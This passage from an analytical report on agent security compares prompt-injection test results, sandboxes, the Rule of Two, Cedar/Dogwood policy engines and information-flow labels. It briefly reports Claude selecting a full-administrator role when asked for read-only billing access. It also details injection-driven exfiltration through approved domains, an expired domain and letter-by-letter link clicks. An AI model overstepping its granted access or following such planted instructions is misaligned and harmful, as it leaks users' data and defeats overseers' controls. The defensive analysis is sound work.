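The best evidence for exempting an agent from checks comes from tests of how well it resists manipulation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which they had withheld from Anthropic, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

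Each product ran both with a reviewing model and without one. Codex calls its unchecked mode Full Access.

| Model | Checks on each action | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | None (bypass mode) | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Reviewing model (auto mode) | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None (Full Access) | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reviewing model (Auto-review) | 5.83% |

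Without checks, 137 of 720 attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (19.03%). If the Claude average covers the same three models as the auto mode result, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Defenders of bypass mode can best support their view by comparing Claude with no checks to GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewing model. Claude did far better, so in this test the choice of model mattered more than the presence of a reviewer. Almost no attacks succeeded against Claude, which left very few for a reviewer to catch. The reviewer did reduce successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two thirds.

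Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it in an announcement promoting its own product. The testers took some care to make it fair. Both agents used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at one described as "high". But the shared connection left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, so Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than complete products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before publication, which could change its result.

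A bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those in the results. Every tested model therefore faced attacks designed for a different model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current one. In *AutoDojo*, new attacks got past a defence that had always stopped the standard attack. The evidence is also limited to 72 kinds of attack, because running a scenario 10 times shows how reliably that attack works but adds no new kinds.

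Other tests give different numbers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in content, about a fifth of the Full Access figure. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark that allows repeated attempts. With one attempt, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude still leads on this benchmark, but its failure rate rises tenfold when attackers have 15 attempts. Attackers can also reach many agents at once. At a success rate of 0.09%, a planted instruction that 10,000 agents read would work about nine times.

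### Damage without an injection

All 72 scenarios had an attacker, and the testers counted only the attacker's successes. An agent that resisted every injection and then deleted the user's database by mistake would have had a perfect score, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence about competence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, reports that coding agents regularly corrupt data, delete files and leak secrets. At Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account before auto mode blocked it.

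The results also don't show a model's intentions. A model may refuse a stranger's instructions out of loyalty to the user or because the instructions don't serve some goal of its own, and the attack success rate would be the same in both cases.

Some manipulation attacks don't require the agent to do anything that looks wrong. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a software package whose instructions tell developers to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. An agent that follows the instructions does what a careful developer would do with any unfamiliar package, and Willison cannot see how any version of auto mode would prevent the theft. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant human approval and wants more independent confirmation of the injection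 results.

Anthropic's models did best without checks, but the company describes skipping permissions as unsafe in most situations and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison responded to the results by working harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

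## The view that agents should be confined, not given rules for each action

Willison's approach confines the agent. The user decides in advance which files, websites and credentials the agent can reach, then lets it do anything within those limits. Nobody has to predict its commands or judge each one. Rushby's separation kernel confined ordinary user programs in much the same way.

The economist paulgp argues in *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents* that whether bypass mode is acceptable depends entirely on the environment, not on how much the user trusts the model. This is too strong, because the expected damage also depends on how often the agent does something harmful, and the Trajectory Labs tests found large differences between models. But a user can check which files the agent can reach before starting it, and has no equally direct way to check how it will behave.

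### How a coding agent's sandbox works

Suppose an agent in Claude Code runs a project's tests, and the test script tries to download a package. With the sandbox on, Claude Code starts the script inside a restricted environment, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. The same limits apply to every program the script starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system enforces these limits on the running process, so they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

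The script can write to the project folder, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. Even there, it cannot change Claude Code's settings or the project's git hooks, which are scripts that git, a version-control program, runs automatically. A command that could edit these files could give itself more access or add code that runs later outside the sandbox. By default, though, the script can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access tokens.

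The script has no direct route to the network. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox on the same machine, which checks the site's name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. If the package site isn't on it, the script normally waits while Claude Code asks the user.

Users can also protect credentials, but only those they list. One setting hides a credential from sandboxed commands. Another gives the commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when a request leaves for an approved site. This lets the commands use the credential without holding it. The proxy has to decrypt and rewrite the request to do this, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental.

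The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. If the network were restricted but file access were not, the agent could tamper with the system to regain network access.

OpenAI's Codex uses the same approach with stricter network defaults, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes:

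| Default | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on at the start | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, temporary directory, added folders | Workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network | Allowed domains only, through the proxy | Off |
| Protected inside the project | Claude Code's settings, git hooks, shell startup files | Git's data and Codex's own settings |

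Codex users who turn the network on get unrestricted access unless they also turn on a proxy with a list of domains. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

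### Fewer prompts, and some gaps

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company did not explain how it measured this, and the figure does not show how sandboxing affected the number of accidents. Still, the removed prompts may not have offered much protection, since users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's later post on auto mode.

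The 2025 announcement also claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Anthropic's documentation now says the sandbox reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary". The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access.

This matters for the developer who wants a summary of GitHub issues by email. The agent reads the issues through one server and sends the message through another, so neither step involves a sandboxed command. Even with the sandbox on, a planted issue could still make the agent leak the private projects. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. But that boundary still has to let the servers reach GitHub and the mail provider,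 or the agent cannot do the task.

Some commands that fail inside the sandbox can also be run again outside it, usually after the agent asks for approval from the user or a reviewing model. In bypass mode, the second attempt runs without approval, and the proxy also allows sites not on the list. Separate settings close both gaps. A developer who turns on the sandbox to make bypass mode safer but doesn't change those settings gets much less protection than the word "sandbox" suggests.

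### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A sandbox needs lists of folders and domains. Willison and Meta propose coarser rules about which capabilities a single agent should have at the same time.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the three conditions he had identified in the GitHub attack the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of injections, but he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. Vendors can lock down their own products after an attack, but they cannot protect a user who connects one company's mail tool to another's web browser. He advises such users to avoid combining all three conditions. He later wrote that the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

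Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Property C is broader than Willison's condition of outside communication. The rule therefore also covers an attack in which an injected agent deletes a company's database, because this changes the state of a sensitive system even though it leaks nothing.

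Meta's example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The bot reads the spam, follows the instructions, gathers the messages and calls its tool for sending email. Removing any one property breaks this sequence:

| Property removed | Change to Email-Bot | What happens to the attack | Cost to the user |
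|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | No summaries of strangers' mail |
| B | It has no access to sensitive data | The bot finds nothing worth stealing | No help with the real inbox |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or the user checks each draft | The message to the attacker does not go out | Mail to new people needs approval |

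If the designer removes C, the injection still works and the bot still tries to send the stolen mail, but the attempt fails. Security therefore doesn't depend on the model detecting the injection. The attacker can still distort the summary that the user reads, which Meta counts among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent.

An agent may also change its two properties partway through a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A web page may have planted an instruction in its context by then, but the agent can't send out what it finds. Communication must stay off after the switch, since restoring it would let the agent leak the private data. Data labels allow finer control by tracking individual pieces of information instead of restricting the whole session.

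ChatGPT's optional security setting, Lockdown Mode, limits external communication. Browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the mode because its limits don't rely on a model that an attacker might also fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attackers. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes the company's warning that apps the user has enabled may still pose a risk.

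### Leaks through allowed channels

An allowlist controls where data may go, but a harmful request can still go through a permitted site. According to Willison, several attacks on real products have worked this way.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. The security company Prompt Armor wrote a prompt injection containing an attacker's key to that service. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. The restriction didn't prevent this because the account was on an approved domain.

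Salesforce limited which sites its agent's output could load images from, but one of the allowed domains had expired. Researchers registered it, and a planted instruction then made the agent request an image from a URL that contained customers' email addresses.

A flaw in Claude's web-fetching tool let an attacker extract private data using only links the tool was allowed to follow. The tool refused addresses that the model had made up, so the agent could not add private data to a web address, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the agent to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. The sequence of clicks gave him the user's name, home city and employer. Rushby's Secret clerk leaked the word ENIGMA in the same way, through a series of requests that were each allowed. Anthropic fixed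 the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

Even emails to Email-Bot's trusted recipients may not be safe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. A hijacked agent could include an image in the message, and when the user opened the message, their mail program contacted the attacker's site.

In each of these cases the agent still had a way to communicate, so they don't refute Willison's rule. They do show how hard it is to know that a designer has removed that capability. A proxy that checks only the name of a site can't distinguish a harmless upload from an upload of a stolen file. A proxy that reads the request could, but somebody would then have to write rules about requests.

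### What the boundary costs

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off when it built a sandbox for Windows. Codex would have been unsafe with no limits on writing files, but very tight limits would have made it constantly ask for approval.

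Claude Code's documentation gives many examples. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved site. The usual remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that the command then has the user's full access. If the command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and run its own code outside the sandbox. Like the KSOS spooler's exemption, the exclusion gives a program far more access than it needs.

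A sandbox is also a kind of policy. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex profile as a named policy that combines rules for files and network destinations. Supporters of confinement still have to write rules, but these rules cover the places an agent can reach, which change less from task to task than the commands it runs.

### Disposable machines and narrow credentials

The usual response to the problem of access is to give the agent a disposable computer. Willison has had success with services such as Codex Cloud, which run the agent's code on the provider's machines. The agent can install or delete anything there, while the user's own files are kept elsewhere. He has also explored an external sandbox, which contains only the code the agent runs and not the agent itself.

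Running an agent on a disposable machine limits accidental damage better than it limits leaks. The agent needs a copy of the project to work on, and deleting the machine afterwards does not recover a stolen copy. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without restrictions in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available inside, including Codex's credentials.

Narrow credentials reduce what someone can do with them if they are stolen. Willison recommends giving coding agents keys only to accounts that are separate from the live product and have strict spending limits. According to Anthropic, the web version of Claude Code goes further and keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox. The agent receives a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing changes only to the configured branch, then attaches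 the real token and passes the request to GitHub.

Such a proxy would probably have stopped the agent that tried to delete old branches from the shared server. It gives the agent the outside access it needs without granting everything the token permits. But it checks the content of each git request, so this boundary itself applies rules to individual actions.

### Agents that work across applications

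Confinement suits coding agents because most of their work takes place in one folder. An agent built into the operating system, however, is useful because it can read a message in one application and act on it in another. Phones keep applications apart so that a game cannot read the user's bank messages. An agent that can operate several applications creates a path between them, and confining it to one would remove the reason for having it.

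Claude Code already has this problem on a small scale. When the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox, with a permission prompt for each application. On a Mac, the sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control one another. Some tools need these messages, but according to Anthropic, allowing them lets sandboxed commands start other applications outside the sandbox without asking the user.

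For web browsers, Christodorescu and colleagues point to a possible boundary at the messages that the browser sends to websites. A system called ceLLMate checks these messages because their meaning is clearer than that of clicks. The same click might open a page or pay a bill, so a rule about clicks means little. ceLLMate depends on information from each site's developers, and predicting the right policy from a user's request remains an open problem. The method would not cover a desktop program that works only on local files, because such a program sends no messages to websites.

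### Permitted but unwanted actions

Confinement also does little about mistakes made inside the boundary. The agent that misunderstood "cancel my job" needed access to the computing cluster to do what the user asked. If the same access covers other people's jobs, restricting which machines the agent can reach cannot stop it from cancelling the wrong job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Meta likewise says its rule cannot prevent agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

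Security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend using both kinds of control. In September 2026 guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they warn against giving any one agent all three of Willison's capabilities. But they put the most weight on denying every tool call by default, with a policy engine that evaluates what each call touches and what happens if it goes wrong.

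## The view that every tool call should pass written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a policy engine of the kind its guidance recommends. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* puts the control at the tool call, because a model can affect the outside world only through tool calls. It treats the model as an untrusted requester. Nobody can rely on the model's plan, so the model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits.

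Instructions in a prompt and safe behavior learned in training both stop working if a prompt injection succeeds. A rule engine still makes the same decision about the same tool call, whatever text led the model to make it.

AWS finds drawbacks in each of several alternatives. A fixed workflow is predictable, but it prevents the agent from adapting. Asking a person to approve each step leads to the fatigue that Fisher described. Checks written into each tool are harder to get round than a prompt, but they end up scattered across many programs and are hard to audit. A single engine between the agent and its tools avoids this, but AWS says its rules must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Anderson similarly required the reference monitor to be small enough to analyse.

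### One refund, from request to decision

AWS announced its engine, AgentCore Policy, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (December 2025). The engine works at a gateway, a server that receives the agent's tool calls and passes them on to the tools. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access decisions.

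AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a customer-service agent that asks for a refund of $450 on order 12345. The gateway intercepts the call. It also receives a login token, a signed record of who is using the agent. From these it builds a request with four parts:

| Part | Value in this case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | User 123, with the username "refund-agent" | Login token |
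| Action (which operation) | The refund tool | Tool call |
| Resource (what it applies to) | The refund gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context (the details) | Order 12345, $450 | Arguments written by the model |

The engine compares this request with its rules. One rule permits "refund-agent" to use the refund tool through this gateway if the amount is below $500. The request matches, so the gateway passes the call to the tool. If the agent had asked for $600, no rule would have matched, and the gateway would have blocked the call.

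The username is more reliable than the amount, because the login system issued the token and the model cannot change the username. The model can write any amount, and the rule doesn't ensure that the amount is correct, but it keeps a wrong amount below $500.

### Default deny, and forbid over permit

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids. The engine combines them like this:

allowed = (at least one permit rule matches) and (no forbid rule matches)

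With no rules, the engine refuses everything, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's default deny. Suppose the shop adds a rule that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $450 refund on a four-month-old order then matches both rules, and the engine refuses it because forbid overrides permit, regardless of the order in which it reads the rules. Whoever is responsible for the 90-day limit can therefore add it without studying every permission that other teams have written.

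A carelessly written forbid rule can also cancel a permission altogether. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every gold refund. Automated analysis can find conflicts like this before the rules take effect. An operator can also run the engine in a mode that only logs its decisions, to learn which legitimate calls the rules would block.

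The gateway also applies the rules before the agent tries to call a tool. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always forbid.

Cedar can only allow or deny a call. Some calls need a third outcome, in which the system holds the call until a person reviews it. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine with all three outcomes. A small client next to the agent sends each call to a central server, which can allow it, deny it or queue it for a reviewer, who can inspect the rules that matched. The paper reports no tests of the system, so it is not evidence that the design works.

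### Calls that pass one at a time

A sequence of tool calls can be unacceptable even if each call is acceptable on its own. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that looks up one customer's account and then transfers money to a different one. Another agent places a series of orders, each just under the amount that needs approval, that together exceed the budget. A Cedar rule cannot catch either problem because it applies only to the current request and has no record of earlier ones.

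In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds this record. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and forbid still overrides permit. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine keeps a history for each session, a series of calls that share an identifier. It records a "request" event for a call it authorises, a "response" event when the tool succeeds, and an "error" event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. Rules can then use four kinds of condition on these events:

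- "Formerly within" requires that a matching event happened during a set period. An agent may sell shares, for instance, only if somebody approved the sale of the same number of the same shares in the past hour.
- "Since within" requires that one event happened during the period and that some condition has held from then on. It can make an approval good for a single use: the engine permits a transfer if an approval came within the past hour and no transfer has completed since.
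- Count gives the number of matching events. A rule can refuse the fourth transfer in five minutes.
- Sum adds up a field, such as the amounts of all transfers in the period.

The share-sale rule also lets AgentCore hold a call. The engine blocks the sale until the history contains an approval, and the agent can then try again.

### Four calls to a bank

Two of the rules in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* can control an agent that pays a bank's customers. One tool takes a customer's name or number and returns their account number and balance. Another transfers money. In simplified notation, the policy is:

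```
permit lookup

permit transfer
  when formerly within 1 hour:
    a completed lookup returned this destination account

forbid transfer
  when sum of amounts requested within 1 hour >= 3000
```

AWS's own version of the running total covers five minutes. This one uses an hour for both conditions. The agent makes four calls in one session and waits for each answer before it makes the next:

| Time | Call | Decision | Reason |
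|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Look up a customer | Permit | The first rule permits every lookup. The tool returns account 4417. |
| 10:05 | Transfer $2,000 to account 4417 | Permit | A lookup returned this account five minutes ago, and the total is $2,000. |
| 10:10 | Transfer $500 to account 9032 | Refuse | No lookup returned account 9032, so no permit rule matches. |
| 10:20 | Transfer $1,500 to account 4417 | Refuse | The lookup is recent enough, but this transfer and the $2,000 already sent come to $3,500, so the forbid rule overrides the permission. |

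The engine includes the current request in the sum, so it can refuse the transfer that would break the limit instead of the one after it. The lookup expires at 11:00, and the agent has to repeat it before paying account 4417 again.

These rules stop an agent from sending money to an account number it has invented or copied wrongly. They don't establish that the customer should be paid. An attacker who is also a customer of the bank could plant an instruction for the agent to look up the attacker's account and send $2,900 to it, and the transfer would meet both conditions. The running total would limit the loss but not prevent it.

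### What the history can miss

The program that calls the gateway chooses the session identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. This makes the permit rule for transfers stricter, because the agent has to look up the account again, but it loosens the forbid rule by resetting the transfer total to zero. An agent that could open sessions freely could pay out $2,900 in each.

AWS warns that its rate limits are not a hard limit on a caller who controls the identifier. The software that sets the identifier therefore has to be out of the agent's reach. The gateway has a separate limit for each user across sessions, but that limit covers requests, model tokens and connection time, not dollars.

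Agents can also make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers, blocks the third.

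Two simultaneous transfers could also share a single-use approval, because neither would have completed when the engine checked the other. Changing the rule to count requested transfers instead of completed ones would not fix this, because the current request would itself count as having used up the approval. The rule's author would need to add another rule limiting how many transfers the agent can request.

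AgentCore also limits each engine to 25 history-based rules, each with up to three operators and a period of no more than 24 hours, so a team has to enforce a monthly budget somewhere else. Changing one of these rules ends the sessions in progress. InfoQ also reports that rules with history conditions lose the automated analysis available for Cedar, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A team that needs to limit sequences of calls is therefore less able to check its rules in advance.

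### Permissions for a single task

The bank's rules are the same whatever the user asks for, so they permit a transfer to any customer the agent has looked up, even if the user only wanted to know a balance. A policy closer to least privilege has to depend on the task.

In Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues published in 2025, permissions are rules about tool names and arguments. For the developer who wants a project's issues summarised and emailed, the rules could allow the agent to list issues if they belong to that project, and to send email if the recipient is the developer. A model produces the permissions, which can change during the task.

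Suppose an issue refers to a discussion in another project. The agent cannot read that discussion unless a person or program extends its permissions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActGov* that Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to determine whether each update narrows or expands the set of permitted calls. Narrowing the set gives an attacker no new options, but expanding it is riskier because the agent has by then read text from strangers, which may have prompted the request for more access.

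Zhang and colleagues built ActGov, which fixes its rules before any task begins. A model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. A solver tests the draft against safety requirements, and an administrator reviews it. At the start of a task, ActGov uses the user's original request to set a baseline of the minimum tools and resources for that kind of work. Nothing the agent reads later can enlarge the baseline.

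The permitted calls can still change during a task. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay an invoice without giving the account number, which is in a file. ActGov can accept that account as the payee once an earlier permitted step has read it from a source connected with the task. Other rules apply to every task, such as refusing any deletion the user's request didn't call for. A third group of rules requires approval or some other step before a call, for example when the model made up one of the call's arguments.

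While the agent is running, a model's one remaining job is to supply some of the facts that the rules use. For each important argument, it chooses a role from a fixed list, such as payee or calendar participant, and a source, such as "named by the user", "injected content" or "unknown". The rules then decide. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short multiple-choice question leaves less room for error than asking a model whether an action is safe. But a wrong label still leads to a wrong decision. If injected text gets the model to label an attacker's account as one the user named, the rules will treat it as the user's choice.

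### How Progent and ActGov performed

Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. AgentDyn combines 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. They used half of each benchmark's cases to develop ActGov's rules, with GPT-5.5 proposing changes over ten rounds and people reviewing them, and tested on the other half. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of four models:

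| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |

On the AgentDyn test half, ActGov cut successful attacks from 24 to 2 out of 280. Across the four models, its attack success rate was at most 0.7% there and zero on AgentDojo. Progent also stopped most attacks. It let this model complete more tasks than ActGov did on AgentDojo, but it blocked most of the useful work on AgentDyn.

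The comparison gives ActGov an advantage, because only ActGov had rules refined on cases from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues divided the cases by pairing of user task and attack, so the same user task could appear in both halves with a different attack. Several of the 19 rules they released also cover quite specific situations, such as reading a bank balance after making a payment.

ActGov's transfer test suggests how much this preparation mattered. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules made for that benchmark. Completion on AgentDojo fell from 75.5% to 22.4% when the rules came from AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, but rules that block most work will also block most attacks. ActGov's results are good evidence that fixed rules can control familiar tasks, but they give little reason to expect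 the same rules to suit whatever else a user asks for.

### What the engine has to know about a tool

A rule can use only the information that reaches the engine. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary Cedar condition in AgentCore can use only the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway and the arguments. One objection is that a tool's name and a few arguments may reveal little about what will happen when the tool runs.

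In AWS's version of the 90-day refund rule, for example, the agent supplies the order date as an argument. If the agent gives the wrong date, by mistake or because of an injection, the rule can allow a refund on an old order even though it works as written. The engine needs the date from the shop's own records. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes code that runs before the Cedar check and can add facts to the request. The shop could use this code to fetch the date, but the code would then be part of the trusted computing base, since an error in it could defeat the rule.

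A rule on the call does little when the tool is very general, such as one that runs scripts, because the call's argument can be a whole program. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, a system in which the agent writes scripts in a small language that cannot access the computer directly. The scripts have to use operations that Rex provides to open files, contact other machines or restart services. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before it happens, so a script with permission only to read a log cannot delete it.

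According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026), Rex also guards against changes between the check and the action. A file name could point to a harmless file when Rex checks it and a different one when Rex acts, so where possible Rex works with the file it has already opened. The drawback is that the agent can do only what Rex has an operation for. Zechner's objection that an agent able to write code can get round the checks doesn't apply to these scripts, but it does apply if the agent also has an ordinary command line.

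Even a permitted database search can return records that the user should not see. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes sales and finance staff who share one agent. The agent passes the employee's identity with each request, and the database returns only records for that person's department. This partly addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the agent has no wider access of its own to misuse. According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), the head of AWS, Matt Garman, wants an agent to have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer.

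The tool's description may also be wrong. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, point out that agents now have to trust the documentation of tools written by others. A tool listed as a currency converter could upload the user's files, and a rule that permits currency conversion would let it run. They propose analysing the tool's code to find its effects, then running the tool in a sandbox that checks those effects.

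To enforce a rule about what an agent may do, and not merely about which names it may call, the engine needs at least the following:

| What the engine has to know | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's effects | It deletes a record or sends data out | A ban on deletion misses a tool called "archive" that deletes |
| The meaning of each argument | One field is the payee and another is the payer | A rule about recipients checks the wrong account |
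| How one tool's output relates to another's input | A lookup returns the kind of account number that a transfer needs | The engine cannot require a lookup before a transfer |
| Whose authority the tool uses | The user's, or a shared account's | A permitted search returns other people's records |
| Other routes to the same resource | The agent can also reach the payment service from a command line | The agent makes the transfer without going through the engine |

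ActGov's catalogue covers much of this by marking which tools send data out, delete things or change state, and which arguments specify a recipient. But somebody has to prepare these entries for every tool and update them when a tool changes.

The last row of the table is about complete mediation. AgentCore's rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway, so an agent with a payment credential and an open network connection can bypass them. AWS's newer service, Greenlight, therefore blocks any tool or network destination that a team hasn't approved. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. A large company may still have agents on several providers' systems, each with separate controls. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research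 company Forrester, told Observer that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this problem. She also recommends that customers find ways to test a provider's controls independently.

Two calls can match on all these facts and still have different origins. A $500 transfer to account 4417 may be the user's own request, or the agent may have found the instruction in a stranger's email and looked up the account first. The tool, the arguments and the recorded calls are the same in both cases.

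## Rules about where data came from and where it may go

Suppose the developer in the GitHub example keeps a private release plan that only the developer and a colleague, Maya, may read. The agent often has to read the plan and often has to email outside contributors, so rules on single calls have to permit both. If a planted issue leads the agent to paste the plan into an email to a contributor, those rules allow both the read and the email. A history rule like those Dogwood offers could refuse all outside email once the agent has opened the plan, but it would also block emails that contain nothing from the plan.

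The developer needs a rule that text from the plan may go only to people who may read the plan. When the agent calls the email tool, enforcing this rule requires knowing where the body of the message came from. Security researchers call this information-flow control.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to every value an agent handles. In its fullest form the label holds two sets: the people who may read the value, and the people who may have written some of it. A value derived from two others, x and y, inherits the restrictions of both:

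readers(new) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(new) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only someone who may read both inputs may read the result, and anyone who could have written either input could have influenced it. If the agent summarises the public issues in the light of the release plan, the labels are:

| Value | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Anyone | Anyone |
| Release plan | Developer, Maya | Developer, Maya |
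| Summary of both | Anyone | Developer, Maya |

The system then makes two checks before a tool runs. The confidentiality check allows an email only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The summary may go to Maya but not to a contributor, however the model has reworded the plan, because the label depends only on the inputs.

The integrity check tests whether untrusted text influenced the decision to make the call, or any argument that matters, such as the recipient. Most systems reduce the set of writers to "trusted" or "untrusted" here. A confidentiality check alone limits what a prompt injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection, so an injected agent could still send Maya something false.

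The labels have to be right to begin with. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely.

Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped a model's answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once the agent has read one public issue, everything it writes counts as untrusted and the integrity check blocks most of what it tries next. When Costa and colleagues added the checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, it completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, down from 98.8%, with no attacker present.

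### CaMeL

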